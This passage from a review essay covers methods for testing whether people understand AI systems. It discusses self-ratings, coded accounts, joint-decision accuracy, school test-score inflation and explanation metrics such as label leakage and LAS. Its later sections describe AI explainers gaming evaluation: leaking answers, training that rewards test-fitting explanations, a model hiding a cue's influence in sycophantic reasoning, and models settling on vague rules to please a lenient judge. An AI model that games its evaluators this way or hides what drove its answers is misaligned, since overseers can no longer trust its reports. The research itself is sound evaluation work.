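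Self-ratings can also miss a real gain. Most participants in *Better Together?* (2024) gave the same rating before and after studying explanations of an AI, but said in interviews that they understood it better. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged their understanding by a higher standard the second time. This shift is a serious problem for any study that measures gains by subtracting the first rating from the second.

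How people get an explanation seems to matter too. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 students predicted how well they could explain four topics, wrote their explanations and then rated them. Beforehand, some had asked a chatbot about the topics, some had read the same information directly, and a control group had read nothing. The chatbot group had the largest gap between prediction and later rating, and wrote less accurate explanations than the students who had read the information directly. Without the written explanations, the researchers could not have known that the chatbot group had learned less.

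### Accounts in people's own words

A written account can show that someone with a good prediction score was using a wrong rule, as it did for some participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment with heatmaps. *Measures for explainable AI* describes many ways to collect such accounts. People can think aloud as they work, draw a diagram, explain the system back to the researcher, or point out what is wrong with a faulty explanation.

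Coders count how many of an expert's statements a user's account contains, which requires judgement. In one example, an expert's explanation of cruise control contains six statements, including that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user writes that the unit "has to know how fast the car is going". One coder might count this as a match, while another might not because the user hasn't said where the unit gets the speed from.

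Researchers therefore often have two people code the same accounts and report how often they agree. This can look better than it is. Suppose two coders read a hundred officers' accounts of the loan model, and each decides that ten of them mention the postcode rule. If they had picked their ten at random, they would still agree on about 82 accounts, mostly ones that both had marked "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

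κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agreed on 88 accounts, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. They would have achieved only a third of the possible agreement beyond chance, and researchers couldn't tell with much confidence which officers knew the rule. Even perfect agreement would only mean that the coders were counting the same thing. Both might record that an officer mentioned debt, even though she had no idea how much debt leads to a refusal.

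Accounts also depend on how well people express themselves. An officer who writes easily can repeat the explanation in good prose, while one who can reliably predict what the model will do may write two vague lines. Hoffman and colleagues accept that people can't always say what they know, but think that most can say a good deal if the researcher gives them enough structure, for instance by asking when the system might go wrong. But a specific question can supply the answer. Asking "Does the model treat all districts alike?" would make most officers suspect that it doesn't. People could instead choose the description that best fits their beliefs, which requires no writing, but they may recognise a rule that they could never have produced themselves.

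The order of tasks also matters. Writing an account before a prediction test may raise people's scores, because explaining something to yourself helps you learn it. If they write the account after the test, they may have picked up the rule from the test cases.

Coding participants' accounts takes a lot of time, so Hoffman and colleagues suggest collecting them from only ten or twelve people. If the quality of the accounts correlates with performance, later studies could measure performance alone. But this sample is too small to establish whether it does. With twelve participants, an observed correlation of .50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.10 to .83.

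### Choosing a model and finding a fault

Practical tasks don't require people to write well. People can show what they understand by choosing between AI systems or noticing that one is broken.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, showed 60 people five images that three classifiers had labelled identically. Only the explanations differed, and participants had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers' actual accuracies were 84, 72 and 57 per cent. Participants chose once, spent about fifteen minutes either discussing an explanation with one of two chatbots or studying it alone, then chose again. Those who talked to the chatbot trained for such discussions improved most.

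All three classifiers gave the same labels, so participants could not choose between them by checking which was right. The researchers had selected images on which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible-looking explanations, such as highlights on distinctive parts of the object rather than on the background. They wanted the choice to be easy for anyone who understood the explanations, but this also made it easy for anyone who just picked the most sensible-looking picture. That habit would fail with an accurate classifier whose explanations looked odd. The discussions also covered only the most accurate classifier, so participants had spent fifteen minutes with an explanation from the one they were supposed to pick. This could have raised scores overall, but it is unlikely to have caused the chatbot's advantage, because the group that studied alone had seen the explanation too.

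In a fault-finding task, researchers break a system in a known way and see whether people notice. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, did this with AI systems that answer questions about pictures. For half the questions, they secretly gave the systems the picture in shades of grey, while participants saw it in full colour. The researchers used only questions that the systems answered correctly in colour and wrongly in grey. Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the systems' explanations. All participants rated how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

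If explanations helped people find the fault, the ratings for colour should have dropped more than the others, but they did not. Explanations generally made the systems seem more competent, whether or not the systems had received colour input. One system's explanation for its answer about a grey picture was that the trees were green.

This is good evidence that a fluent explanation can hide a fault, but weaker evidence about whether people could learn to spot one. Each participant saw a mixture of systems, with and without colour, so nobody could watch one faulty system for long enough to see a pattern. The explanations were also partly responsible for people missing the fault, since a system that names colours it can't detect gives people false information about itself.

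Suspicion can also threaten validity in this kind of task. An officer who reports a fault in every model will find all the real ones, so researchers need to include some systems that work properly and to count how often officers report faults in them. The questions with colour pictures gave Sieker and colleagues such a comparison.

### Deciding with the AI's help

In a joint decision task, people see the AI's recommendation and make the final decision themselves. The score is the share of decisions that turn out right. This is close to what the bank wants from its officers, but the score can rise just because people follow the AI more often.

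Suppose the loan model recommends approving or refusing each applicant, and its recommendation is right in a share A of cases. An officer accepts a share r of its right recommendations and a share w of its wrong ones. With only two options, she is right whenever she accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one:

joint accuracy = A × r + (1 − A) × (1 − w)

If the model is right 85 per cent of the time, four invented officers would score as follows:

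| Officer | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Trusting | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Notices half the mistakes | 90% | 50% | 84% |

An explanation that made doubtful officers trusting would raise their scores by 21 points without helping them tell good recommendations from bad ones. The officer who notices half of the model's mistakes understands something important about it, but she scores a point less than the one who accepts every recommendation. If the model were wrong on half the test cases, she would score 70 per cent and he would score 50. Reporting r and w separately would show the difference between them in either test.

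Explanations seem to increase reliance of this kind. Sieker and colleagues describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which highlighted words made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether correct or not. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the explanations in that study did not make people and the AI more accurate together.

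A simpler test can stand in for real decisions only if the same explanations help people most in both. For example, if income decides most of the cases in a prediction test, people might score best with an explanation that leaves out postcodes, even though officers would catch more unfair refusals with one that includes them.

According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary of Buçinca and colleagues' *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), neither people's ratings nor tests of their mental models were good predictors of how well explanations helped people and an AI work together, so the paper recommends measuring joint performance itself. That suits a bank that only wants better decisions, but joint accuracy alone is a poor measure of understanding. Two tests of understanding can also disagree. *Towards Human-centered Explainable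 AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, mentions one in which asking people to manipulate the AI's output revealed differences that did not appear when people were asked to predict the output (forward simulation).

### Which abilities each design samples

The table below shows which designs test each of the six abilities that Speith and colleagues count as part of understanding. None of them tests the ability to design a system, and the two kinds of rating do not directly test any ability.

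| Design | Usual score | Abilities sampled | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or experience scale | Total of the ratings | None directly | A good general impression raises every rating |
| Self-rated understanding | A single rating | None directly | People overestimate what they know, or change their standard |
| Forward simulation | Share of correct predictions | Predicting | An incomplete rule does well on ordinary cases |
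| Counterfactual simulation | Share of correct predictions | Predicting, and part of intervening | The result depends on which changes the testers choose |
| Changing an input to flip the output | Success, or size of the change | Intervening | The explanation may state the change needed |
| Written or spoken account | Share of an expert's statements | Explaining | Fluent people can repeat phrases, and others can't say what they know |
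| Choosing the best model | Share of correct choices | Recognising and assessing | The most sensible-looking explanation may give away the answer |
| Finding a planted fault | Faults found, set against false alarms | Assessing | Suspicious people find more faults |
| Deciding with the AI's help | Share of correct decisions | Assessing, if the AI is wrong often enough | Following the AI more often raises the score |

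## How school test scores rise without matching gains in learning

A loan officer's score on any of these tests can go up even if she has learned little about the model. Researchers can't detect this from the score alone, and studies of explanations seldom include a second test that would show it. Education researchers in the United States have been comparing pairs of tests since the late 1980s, when schools came under pressure to report better results. They call it score inflation when scores rise more than the improvement in the target warrants. The target is the whole range of knowledge and ability that a score is meant to represent, such as third-grade mathematics.

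### A district retakes its old test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. Every spring the district gave its pupils a commercial multiple-choice test and published each school's results. In 1987 it switched from one test, which the researchers call Test C, to a similar one, Test B.

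The district reported scores as grade equivalents, which give the grade and month in which an average American pupil reaches that score. A school year counts as ten months, so 4.2 means two months into fourth grade. An average pupil taking the test in the spring of third grade would score 3.7.

In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C and 3.7 in the first year of Test B. By 1990 the median had risen to 4.3. Parents who saw only these figures might have concluded that the schools had a bad year and then recovered.

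In 1990 the researchers gave the old test, Test C, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. If these pupils knew as much mathematics as those of 1986, they should have scored about as well, but the median school scored 3.83, about four months lower. The gap between the two tests in 1990 was wider still, because the publisher had set Test C's national averages seven years before Test B's. On updated averages, the median school scored 3.7 on Test C, about six months below its score on Test B.

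| Year | Test | Was it the district's own test that year? | Median school in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | Yes, for the last time | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | Yes, for the first time | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | Yes | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | No | 3.83, or 3.7 on updated averages |

Some schools had much larger gaps. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Changes in the population don't explain the overall fall, since the share of minority pupils in these schools had hardly changed on average.

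The reading results were less consistent. The median school's score fell by eight months when the district changed tests, then rose by only one month over the next three years. In 1990 the median schools scored about the same on Tests B and C. This fits inflation reasonably well, because scores on Test B had barely risen and so had little room to be inflated. But pupils scored four months lower on Test C than in 1986, which suggests the 1986 reading scores may have been too high as well.

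The researchers also checked whether the gap in mathematics arose because pupils didn't try hard on an extra test that had no consequences. They gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the district's own testing. This form had no consequences either, so pupils who weren't trying should have done worse on it. The 136 pupils who took the mathematics part were at the 78th percentile both times, and the reading and vocabulary results differed by no more than two percentile points. Koretz and colleagues acknowledge that practice on the first form could have hidden some loss of effort on the second. But the two effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly in all three subjects.

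Test C might also have covered different mathematics, so the researchers wrote another test that matched the content of Test B but used other kinds of questions, including open-ended ones. Because these might have been harder for anyone, they used two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. Pupils in the original district still scored lower on the new test than on Test B, by seven months in mathematics and three months in reading. The researchers conclude that teachers must have been concentrating on content specific to Test B. They inferred this from scores, but it explains the results better than low effort or a difference in subject matter does.

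### Which questions improved in Chicago

In 1996–97, Chicago began holding back pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades who scored too low on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. It also put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that by 2000 scores were higher than predicted from earlier trends and pupils' backgrounds, by about 0.30 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.20 in reading. The mathematics gain is enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile.

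Chicago's pupils also took a state test that did not affect whether they moved up a grade. Their scores on it were already rising before the policy began and kept rising afterward, but without a jump like the one on the Iowa test.

The city used the same version of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could compare answers to identical questions. By 1998, the share of correct answers had risen by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, but by 1.7 points on more complex skills such as estimation and problem-solving. The state test had fewer plain computation questions, which helps explain why pupils gained less on it. Pupils still learned something useful, since calculating with fractions was among the skills that improved most.

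Reading gains were about the same for every type of question, but they were larger near the end of the test. Pupils improved by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 points on the last fifth, probably because more of them kept concentrating to the end. If so, the earlier scores had understated how well pupils could read, and part of the rise made the scores more accurate without any new learning. Similarly, an explanation of an AI system could raise people's scores on a prediction test merely by keeping them interested.

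Similar gaps have appeared elsewhere. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) reports that eighth-grade mathematics scores on New York's state test rose by more than half a standard deviation between 2005 and 2009. The state's pupils gained less than a tenth of a standard deviation on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that schools rarely prepare for. Ho and Polikoff warn that such a gap can have several causes. For example, weaker pupils may start to skip the state test, or pupils may come to take it more seriously. A second test can therefore show that a gain is specific to the first one, but finding out why takes further evidence, such as the parallel form or Jacob's comparison of questions.

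### Test weights and inference weights

In 1979, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law, and inflated school test scores are one example of it. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, cite the law to explain why score inflation is unsurprising. They add that it is no reason to stop holding schools to account, because the benefits can outweigh the distortion.

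Campbell's law doesn't specify how a score becomes distorted. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, developed a way to work this out. They treat a test as a collection of performance elements, meaning anything about people's performance that affects either their scores or the conclusions others draw from them. If pᵢ is how well someone does on element i, the score is a function of all the elements:

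S = f(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

An element's test weight is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that element:

tᵢ = ∂S/∂pᵢ

An element's test weight is how fast the score rises as someone improves on that element and stays the same on the others. Each element also has an inference weight, wᵢ, which is its importance to the target. Test weights depend on the questions and the scoring, while inference weights depend on what people want to learn from the score. Testers usually leave the inference weights vague, and Koretz and Béguin think they are hard to express mathematically.

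Comparing the two sets of weights sorts the elements into three groups:

- **Tested elements** matter to the target and appear in the test, though perhaps with the wrong weight. One state test gave coordinate geometry too much weight because its writers kept using it in algebra questions.
- **Implicit elements** matter to the target, but the test leaves them out. There are usually a great many of these, even in a test that covers every topic in the official standards, because each topic can take many forms.
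- **Irrelevant elements** affect the score but don't matter to the target, such as skill at ruling out wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

In Messick's terms, implicit elements are a source of construct underrepresentation, and irrelevant ones of construct-irrelevant variance.

Leaving topics out of a test often does little harm while nobody is preparing for it, because pupils who do well on the tested topics usually do well on the others too. In Education Week (2008), Koretz compares a test to a political poll, which can represent a whole country by asking a small sample of voters. The poll would stop working if a party found out who was in the sample and campaigned only to them. A test can fail similarly once teachers know which topics will come up.

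### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Reallocation means shifting teaching effort from relevant content that is not on the test to relevant content that is. A teacher who drops estimation to spend more time on computation is reallocating. Whether this inflates scores depends on how much the neglected topic matters to what the test is meant to measure.

Coaching means teaching details of a test that do not matter to what the test is meant to measure. Koretz and Béguin found an example in a book that prepares pupils for a Massachusetts test. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so the book recommends learning the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who does this might answer those questions correctly but be unable to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 4 and 7. Coaching can also involve real mathematics. The same book emphasizes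 one rule about the sides of triangles because it often comes up on the test, although many other facts about triangles matter just as much.

Cheating includes showing pupils the questions in advance and correcting their answers afterwards. Reallocation and coaching can inflate scores without anyone breaking a rule.

Coaching of the first kind produces construct-irrelevant variance, because remembering a ratio is not the skill the question is meant to test. Reallocation does not fit that idea, because pupils who spend extra time on fractions do get better at them, and fractions are part of mathematics, so the pupils earn their marks. The mistake is to treat their total score as a measure of mathematics as a whole, including the topics their teachers dropped. Checking the questions one at a time would not reveal this problem.

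The loan model can show how large this effect might be. Suppose the bank tests its officers on income and debt cases but not on postcodes, and then runs a course to prepare them for the test. The course concentrates on income and leaves officers less inclined to think that postcodes matter. Mastery of each rule runs from 0 to 1, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
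| Test weight | .7 | .3 | 0 |
| Inference weight | .4 | .3 | .3 |
| Mastery before the course | .5 | .5 | .5 |
| Mastery after the course | .9 | .6 | .3 |

Before the course, the weighted average is .50 with either set of weights. Afterwards, the figures are:

score = .7 × .9 + .3 × .6 + 0 × .3 = .81

target = .4 × .9 + .3 × .6 + .3 × .3 = .63

The score has risen by .31 and the target by .13, so .18 of the gain, or more than half of it, is inflation. To see where it comes from, multiply the change in mastery of each rule by the difference between its two weights:

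inflation = (.7 − .4) × .4 + (.3 − .3) × .1 + (0 − .3) × (−.2) = .12 + 0 + .06 = .18

Two thirds of the inflation comes from the test giving too much weight to income, where officers improved most. The other third comes from postcodes, where they got worse in a way the test didn't detect. Debt has the same weight in both, so it adds no inflation.

No officer cheated or was coached here, and their better grasp of the income rule is real. The test was accurate before the course, when both figures were .50. If the course had improved mastery of every rule by .13, the score would also have risen by .13. This kind of inflation requires both a mismatch between the weights and uneven progress across the rules. A test that a bank found accurate before the course may therefore still measure the gain inaccurately.

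The amount of inflation also depends on what the test score is used to infer. Someone who only wanted to know how well officers could handle applications from outside the excluded postcodes might choose inference weights of .7, .3 and 0, and the whole gain of .31 would then be genuine.

### Lax security as a rival explanation

Richard Phelps, a writer on educational testing, disputes much of this research, but in *Dan Koretz's Big Con* (Nonpartisan Education Review) he accepts that score inflation is real and common. Koretz makes the same point in *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing* (Education Next) and adds that the inflation is often very large, but the two disagree about its cause.

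In 1987 a West Virginia doctor, John Jacob Cannell, first drew attention to the problem when he reported that pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial elementary school tests. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, like Cannell, blames lax security and dishonest educators. Many districts ran the tests themselves, used the same questions year after year and let teachers see them beforehand. Education researchers often cite Cannell's findings as evidence that high stakes inflate scores, but Phelps points out that all but one of the tests Cannell analysed had no formal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools.

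Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, argues that university admission tests and licensing exams have very high stakes but show no sign of score inflation. Their organisers keep the questions secret and change them often. He also considers low-stakes tests a poor check on high-stakes ones, because many pupils don't take them seriously.

Phelps has several objections to the 1991 study in particular. Nobody can replicate it, because the district and the tests are still secret. The researchers call the district's testing programme "perceived as high-stakes" but do not specify the stakes. He argues that two tests with different content should not be expected to give the same result, especially after four years in which the curriculum may have changed. He also asks why, if the stakes were real, pupils did just as well on the parallel form, when nothing depended on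 the result.

A likely answer is that the pressure was on the schools. Published results can lead a teacher to change months of lessons without making an eight-year-old try harder on the day. The parallel form is also evidence against cheating as the main cause in this district. Its questions were different, so pupils who had seen the real ones in advance should have done worse on it, but the pupils tested did no worse. This evidence is limited because the group was small and scored higher than the full sample. Jacob notes that classroom cheating in Chicago increased after the policy began but could explain only an extremely small part of the gains.

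Phelps is right that different tests need not give the same results, but the researchers wrote their alternative test to match the content of Test B, and pupils still scored seven months lower on it in mathematics. Koretz argues in Education Week that scores can become inflated even on a test with no misplaced content, because the test still leaves out most of the subject. The 1991 study can fairly be criticized for its secrecy, but comparisons in Chicago and New York used named tests and also showed large gaps.

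Low effort on the second test is a problem for comparisons made in a single year. It matters less when researchers compare trends, as Koretz and Béguin note. Pupils' scores will be too low every year, but the change from one year to the next will be about right unless their effort changes.

Phelps's analysis of Cannell's data gives little support to his own explanation. Across 20 states, tighter security went with slightly more inflation after he controlled for other factors, though the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. He concedes that this is a poor test, because states that ran several tests could choose which one's security to describe. States with a high-stakes test had somewhat less inflation, but this was measured on their other, low-stakes tests, so it is weak evidence about how high stakes affect scores on the tests that carry them.

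His point about admission tests is harder to dismiss. He cites Becker's (1990) review, which found that coaching raised SAT scores by only about 9 points in the verbal section and 16 in mathematics. High stakes alone are evidently not enough to produce large inflation. Ho and Polikoff say the test must also be predictable. High stakes give people a reason to prepare for a particular test, and predictable questions make that preparation more effective. Keeping questions secret and changing them often makes a test less predictable, so both sides should expect similar results from such a test, despite disagreeing about Cannell's data.

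### How far the comparison with explanation tests holds

In an experiment on explanations, the explanation corresponds to teaching, and the no-explanation group's score corresponds to the earlier year's score. The formula for inflation still applies if the change in mastery is replaced with the difference in mastery between the two groups. An explanation that covers income but omits postcodes can therefore inflate a group's advantage in a single session, even if nobody has a reason to game the test.

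The school research is most relevant where people have a reason to raise scores and can use the same kind of test repeatedly. Publication puts some pressure on researchers to raise scores. A team that has invented an explanation method will usually want to show that it helps, and the team may choose the AI, the test cases and the scoring rule. It can also try several versions of the method and publish the one that scores highest. If other teams reuse the test, the methods that spread will be those that suit its questions, even if they do worse on the questions users have.

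Training an AI can create much stronger pressure to raise scores than school testing does. A developer might train a language model to write explanations and reward it whenever they help a simulator predict an AI's outputs. Schools get their results once a year, but a training run can score many thousands of explanations and adjust the model after each batch. If the test has no postcode cases, mentioning postcodes earns the model no extra reward. Training also favours explanations that give away the answer if those score best. All of this can happen without the developer intending it or the simulator or model being dishonest.

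A legal duty to understand an AI system would put an organization in the position most like a school's. If a regulator defined "sufficient understanding" in the proposed European AI Act as a pass mark on a prediction test, the bank would have good reason to train its officers for that test. Officers whose jobs depended on passing would have a reason to share the questions, so Phelps's concerns about test security would apply directly.

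The comparison with schools is much weaker for most experiments so far. Participants are often online volunteers who come for one short session, have never seen the questions and lose little if they do badly. They get a few practice trials rather than a year of lessons aimed at a known test. With so little at stake, they are probably more likely to lose concentration than to try to game the test, which would make their scores too low rather than too high.

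The size of the effect in schools also can't be used to estimate inflation in tests of how well people understand AI. A gap of six academic months in one district doesn't show how much of a twenty-point gain from an explanation is inflation. Researchers would have to measure that with a second test of the same people's understanding, as Baer and colleagues did on a small scale when they asked people to describe the AI's pattern.

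## How an explainer can raise scores without improving understanding

In a test of how well people understand an AI system, the explainer acts as the teacher. It can raise scores without improving understanding, mainly by giving away the answers, covering only what the test covers, or sounding convincing.

Suppose an attribution chart for a loan application is titled "Factors behind this refusal". Anyone who reads the title will predict that the model refused the application, even if they can't interpret the bars. This resembles coaching, because the title only helps people answer the test question.

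An explanation that describes the income rule and leaves out postcodes corresponds to reallocation. People who read it learn something true and relevant. But income counts for more in the test than in what the bank wants its officers to know, so readers' scores rise more than their understanding does.

An explainer that sounds convincing mainly raises people's ratings and makes them accept more of the AI's recommendations. This is closer to coaching than to reallocation, because people can't learn how the model treats applicants from a confident tone.

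An explainer can raise scores without improving understanding even if nobody intends it to. A designer might add the heading to make the chart clearer, and an attribution method might miss the postcode rule because few applications trigger it.

### Label leakage

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced label leakage as a problem for tests of written explanations. They studied language models that answered questions and explained their answers. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options were passing out, death and exhaustion. The model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A reader can pick out the model's answer from this sentence without seeing the question.

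The simulator was another language model, T5. It predicted each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it was right from the explanation alone, the researchers counted that explanation as leaking. They then measured how much the explanations improved the simulator's predictions, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two results. This is the Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability score, or LAS:

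LAS₁ = (1/n₁) × Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ), over the n₁ leaking explanations

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) × Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ), over the n₀ non-leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁)/2

Here aᵢ is 1 if the simulator predicts answer i correctly from the question and explanation, and 0 if it doesn't. The term bᵢ is defined the same way, except that the simulator predicts from the question alone.

Suppose a test has ten items, and eight of the explanations leak:

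| Explanations | Items | Right with explanation | Right without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 8 | 4 | .50 |
| Not leaking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 9 | 5 | .40 |

The raw gain is .40, but LAS is (.50 + 0)/2 = .25, because the leaking explanations make up four fifths of the sample but get only half of the weight in LAS.

The difference matters because leakage is common. Explanations written by people leaked about 85 per cent of the time on the commonsense questions and about 97 per cent of the time on a second dataset, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the second dataset, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 99.97 per cent of the model's answers, yet its LAS was only 4.34 percentage points, with a margin of error of 4.12.

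Hase and colleagues also paid crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. The best predictor of a rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone, while LAS did not predict ratings well. Leaking explanations scored only slightly higher than non-leaking ones, averaging 2.58 against 2.44 on the commonsense questions and 3.21 against 3.02 on the sentence pairs. High ratings therefore don't rule out leakage, and raters may slightly favor explanations that leak.

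### What the adjustment leaves in

Separating the two groups and averaging them doesn't remove the leak inside the leaking group, because the comparison there is still between a simulator that has seen the answer and one that hasn't. In the example, the simulator gets four more of the eight leaking items right when it sees the explanations. The same would happen if all eight explanations said only "the answer is B". LAS would still be .25, and all of it would come from leaked answers.

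Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because there is no second group to average, and that it can be high for no good reason if all but one leak. In the latter case, the one remaining item has as much weight as all the others combined. Suppose 99 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy on their items from 50 to 100 per cent. LAS is then .75 if the remaining explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, .25 if it makes no difference, and −.25 if it turns a right prediction into a wrong one.

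There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced bad explanations for a model that judged whether a sentence fitted a picture. Their explanation generator normally received the picture, the sentence and the model's answer. When it received only the answer, its explanations could convey nothing else about the case, yet they had a LAS of .068, against .047 for explanations based on all three. The gap is small, and Sia and colleagues were promoting a rival measure. Still, a measure of explanation quality should have scored the answer-only explanations well below those based on all three, as LAS did for explanations based on only the picture or only the sentence.

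The test for leakage is also rough. With three possible answers, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will be right by chance a third of the time, and LAS will count those explanations as leaking. When three of the researchers took the simulator's place, they agreed with it about leakage on 78 per cent of 600 items.

An explanation that gives away the answer can still be a good one. If a bank tells an applicant that her income is too low to cover the repayments, she can infer from that sentence alone that it refused her, but the sentence also gives her the reason she needs. Hase and colleagues accept this and do not treat such leakage as a fault in an explanation. It is a mistake, though, to use her prediction of that decision as evidence that she understood the reason.

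Pruthi and colleagues showed that an explanation can give away the answer and still help a model learn. They trained "student" models to predict the verdicts of film reviews, and gave them explanations during training but not in the test. In one experiment, people had highlighted the phrases that supported each verdict, such as "this is one to see", which plainly gives away a positive verdict. With 600 training reviews, the highlights still raised a student's accuracy on new, unmarked reviews from 75.5 to 81.5 per cent.

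They also tried highlights that conveyed only the classifier's answer. They highlighted the first tenth of a review's words if the classifier had judged it positive, and the second tenth if negative. Anyone who saw these highlights during a test could get every answer right. When the test didn't include them, most students did no better than with no explanations, and one fell from 91.5 to 82.8 per cent. One weaker student improved from 71.1 to 77.4 per cent, but random highlights raised its score to 75.8, so most of its gain probably came from having a second task to train on rather than from the information in the highlights.

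### Training explainers with a penalty for leaking

Leakage matters more when developers use a test score as the reward in training. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020, in what they describe as a multi-agent game. One model answered questions and explained its answers, and a simulator learned to predict those answers. In one version of the game, the explaining model's reward was:

reward = α × p(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × p(answer | explanation)

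Each p is the probability the simulator gave to the model's actual answer, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The explaining model scored higher when its explanation helped the simulator and lower when the explanation alone was enough to predict the answer.

This version trained unstably. A version based on the logarithms of the same probabilities worked better, and in one setting it cut leakage from 85.58 to 75.21 per cent. But only one of its four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 points, which means the explanations still made the simulator's predictions worse.

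The penalty can also lower the reward for good explanations. Suppose the loan model refuses someone on £45,000 because of his postcode, and α is .5. If the explanation is "refused because the bank excludes this postcode", the simulator might give the refusal a probability of .95 with the application and .90 without it. The reward is .5 × .95 − .5 × .90 = .025. A vaguer explanation, such as "location mattered here", might lead to probabilities of .70 and .50, and a reward of .10. Training would favour the vague explanation, although an officer would learn more from the specific one.

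### Training explainers to help a simulator

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applied the idea to the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Most of the experiments added a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. A simulator read the model's reasoning and answer, then predicted what the model would answer without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions. If the reasoning misled the simulator, the model rewrote it to state whether the cue had influenced the answer, and was then trained on the new version.

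In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and gave reasons that did not mention the user's opinion. After training, it wrote that it would normally answer "yes" but was adjusting its response to match the user's view. The second explanation gives the simulator the answer to its question and also shows a reader the true cause of the model's answer.

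On the sentence-pair task, the simulator detected 12 per cent of the cases in which a planted cue changed the model's answer before training and 87 per cent after, with false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of the other cases. Hase and Potts also combined detections and false alarms into a single score out of 100. For one large model, this score rose from 35 to 70 on cues that had not appeared in training. When they trained another model on general-knowledge questions, its score also rose by 28 to 47 points on three other sets of questions. These results are hard to explain if the models had only memorised phrases about particular cues.

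The gains were much smaller on other questions. On cues that argued against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53 to 57, even after training on cues of this kind. Hase and Potts also trained models on a wider range of questions that a language model had changed, for example by swapping "most" for "least". The simulator's accuracy on these rose by about two points, compared with 35 for planted cues, though it typically started at around 75 per cent and so had room to rise further. Training on planted cues did not help with the changed questions, or vice versa.

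Even the two points were not always due to better explanations. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw the model's original answer but none of its reasoning also improved, because the model's answers had become easier to predict. Similarly, if the bank removed the postcode rule from its loan model, officers would predict more of its decisions correctly without any change in the explanations. Their raw score would rise, but this would not show that they understood the explanations better. Researchers can separate the two effects by measuring the no-explanation baseline again after training.

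*Would this change your answer?* cites the contrast between 35 and two points as evidence that success with planted cues may overstate how well a method works in general. This fits reallocation. A planted cue is a single known influence. A model that learns to report such influences has learned something real, but these influences are a small part of what affects its answers. In the same paper, training models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour had mixed results and worked less well than training them to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter their behaviour.

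### Vague rules and missing cases

A trained explainer can also score well because the grader is lenient. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe which requests it would refuse, and rewarded descriptions that matched its behaviour. With the simplest version of this training, models often ended up giving the principle "be safe" for every situation. A judge can reconcile that principle with almost any response, so it scores well without helping anyone predict what the model will refuse.

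To prevent this, Pres and colleagues prompted the model to state what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also replaced the single judge with a jury of language models, each prompted to follow a different school of ethics. The jury's verdicts tend to differ when a rule is vague and should be similar when it is precise.

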